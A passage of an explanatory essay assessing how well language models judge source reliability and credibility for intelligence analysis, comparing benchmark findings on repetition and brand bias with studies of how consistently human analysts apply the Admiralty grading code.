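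The researchers found that the models made much worse decisions with degraded information, but this can't show how well they weighed sources. When the researchers replaced a fact, they removed the correct version, and the false one came from a source that looked credible. A skilled analyst would also have done worse, and the test included no analysts for comparison. All three judges were also among the models tested. To build the scenarios, the researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to resolve contradictions between historical accounts, though human experts reviewed the results.

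In a second test, which used real news, Li, Li and Zhou (2026, *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*) asked models 42 questions about the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. The questions covered 11 moments in the first days of the conflict. For each moment, the models read only articles published before it, drawn from 12 outlets and each labelled with its outlet's name. The researchers left in contradictions and several outlets' versions of the same story.

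The models disagreed most visibly over reports from 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Omani mediators had described "significant progress" in talks, while American forces continued to gather. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the diplomatic reports a lot of weight and thought Washington might prefer sanctions to force. Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered this much less likely. The attack fits Claude's reading better, but one outcome is weak evidence of which model judged the reports better. The mediators may have been right about the progress, even though it didn't prevent the war.

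After the attack, the models generally discounted Iranian threats of unlimited retaliation and expected strikes on military targets. This is encouraging, because analysts have to separate what a government threatens from what it is likely to do. But the researchers were studying how models reason and didn't vary the outlets' names or the number of copies, so their results can't show whether either influenced the answers.

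*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 350 reports about hacking groups, which were far longer than the texts in previous tests. The models did poorly, giving inconsistent answers, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. These models are now old, but few newer tests use reports of realistic length.

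### How consistently do analysts grade?

A fair comparison needs a human baseline, and studies suggest that people don't use the Admiralty code especially well. In the earliest study that Kelly and colleagues review, from 1968, people who graded reports mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3, although they were supposed to judge the source's reliability and the information's credibility separately. A 1978 study suggested that graders use the first as a cue to the second. If so, people also partly merge the two grades.

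Analysts interpret the grades inconsistently too. In 1975 Samet showed US Army captains pairs of graded reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and asked which attack was more likely. One report might be an A3 and the other a C1. Samet also asked the captains what probability each grade implied. In about a third of cases, the two sets of answers conflicted or did not clearly agree.

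Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate combinations of grades, without any report attached, on scales from 0 to 100. The analysts rated E1 information as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but A5 information as more trustworthy. The word "trustworthy" apparently led them to think about the source, even though the question was about the information.

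The same ambiguity could affect models. *Brand-as-Memory* asked whether a page was a trustworthy news source, and the outlet's name had more influence than the article's sourcing. An analyst who asks a model whether a report is "trustworthy" might get a judgment of the source when they wanted to know whether the report is true. This is an inference, but it would be easy to check by changing one word in the prompt.

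Researchers expected analysts to answer more consistently when the two grades agreed, and a 2023 study found that they did. Kelly and colleagues scored errors differently and found the analysts least consistent on matching pairs, such as A1 and E5. The 2023 scoring method tends to produce smaller errors when answers are near either end of the scale, which may explain the earlier result. So it is unclear whether conflicting grades make analysts less consistent.

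Finished reports also have faults. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products from the previous decade for failing to meet tradecraft standards and stay independent of politics (CIA, 2026). The president's intelligence advisory board chose the 19 products, so the number is not a neutral error rate, and it doesn't show how often analysts misjudge sources.

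### Which findings probably carry over?

Repetition bias is likely to matter because a credibility rating of 1 requires independent confirmation. A model that counted copies as confirmation would give a 1 to claims that deserve a 3. This is an inference, since no test has shown it with graded reports. The inference is stronger for open sources than for classified reports, because newer models discount copies much better when the prompt states where each report came from. Classified reports usually identify their source in some form, but ten Telegram channels can share an operator without disclosing it.

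The preference for institutions is harder to apply to intelligence analysis, because the experiments used civil registries rather than ministries with something to hide. A model might still give a foreign ministry too high a reliability letter because it is an institution. Preferences for famous outlets probably matter little for secret reports, where the source may be "an official with indirect access" and the model has no reputation to recall.

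The closest evidence for those reports is Zhang and colleagues' test with two observers, in which some models recognised which observer had the better track record but hardly used that information. This suggests that a model could give every source the correct letter and then write a summary that ignores the letters. An agency would need to test the summary too, for instance by regrading a source from B to E and checking whether the conclusion changes. Ellis said the CIA wants to use several AI companies so that no single one can constrain it, and their models may weigh the same source differently.

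If agencies build on commercial models, their tools probably also have the slant those models absorbed in training. An analyst who asks about Beijing's policies in Chinese could get a more favourable account than a colleague who asks in English. Outsiders can't check how much the agencies' own instructions and additional training reduce this slant.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, the outlet's name hardly affected the model's answer when the question was only whether the article cited specific named sources. Asking for the two grades in separate steps might therefore keep them more independent than asking for one verdict. The model would grade the source's record without seeing the claim, then compare the claim with other evidence without seeing the source's name. For the second step, it would still need to be told which reports share an origin, or it would count copies as confirmation.

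### More reading and more trust

The best argument for using models is the amount of material. The articles in the Middle East study totaled about 889,000 words by the last date, which would take a person 59 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The models didn't read everything either, because the researchers dropped older articles once the text exceeded a limit, but an agent can work through a large collection in batches. The CIA's 300 projects included language translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

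Reading more languages gives an analyst more chances to find a local denial or the first version of a claim. A model could also list the original speaker behind every report on a disputed village, while a person with a deadline might do this for only three or four reports. In the Curveball case, a list of almost 100 reports beside a single name would have been hard to mistake for broad confirmation. These benefits are plausible, but the public tests don't compare analysts with and without such a tool.

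They don't measure the opposite risk either. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argues that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that coherent explanations can create an illusion of understanding. Pfaff presents this as an argument, not an experimental result. The worry is reasonable given how models write. A hurried analyst who read Mistral's answer about Volnoye could assume someone had checked the claim because the answer named a ministry as its source.

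An article in The Cipher Brief proposes extending the sourcing standards so that analysts also record the data a model received, the prompts and the reasons for choosing that model. This would let a second analyst repeat the work, but even a complete record of prompts can't show whether anyone opened the original source.

A shared tool also creates a new way for one source to look like several. Suppose analysts at three agencies ask the same model about a Telegram post, and each includes the model's summary in a report. A reader who sees only the reports may think that three agencies reached the same conclusion independently, when all of them rely on one model's reading of one post.
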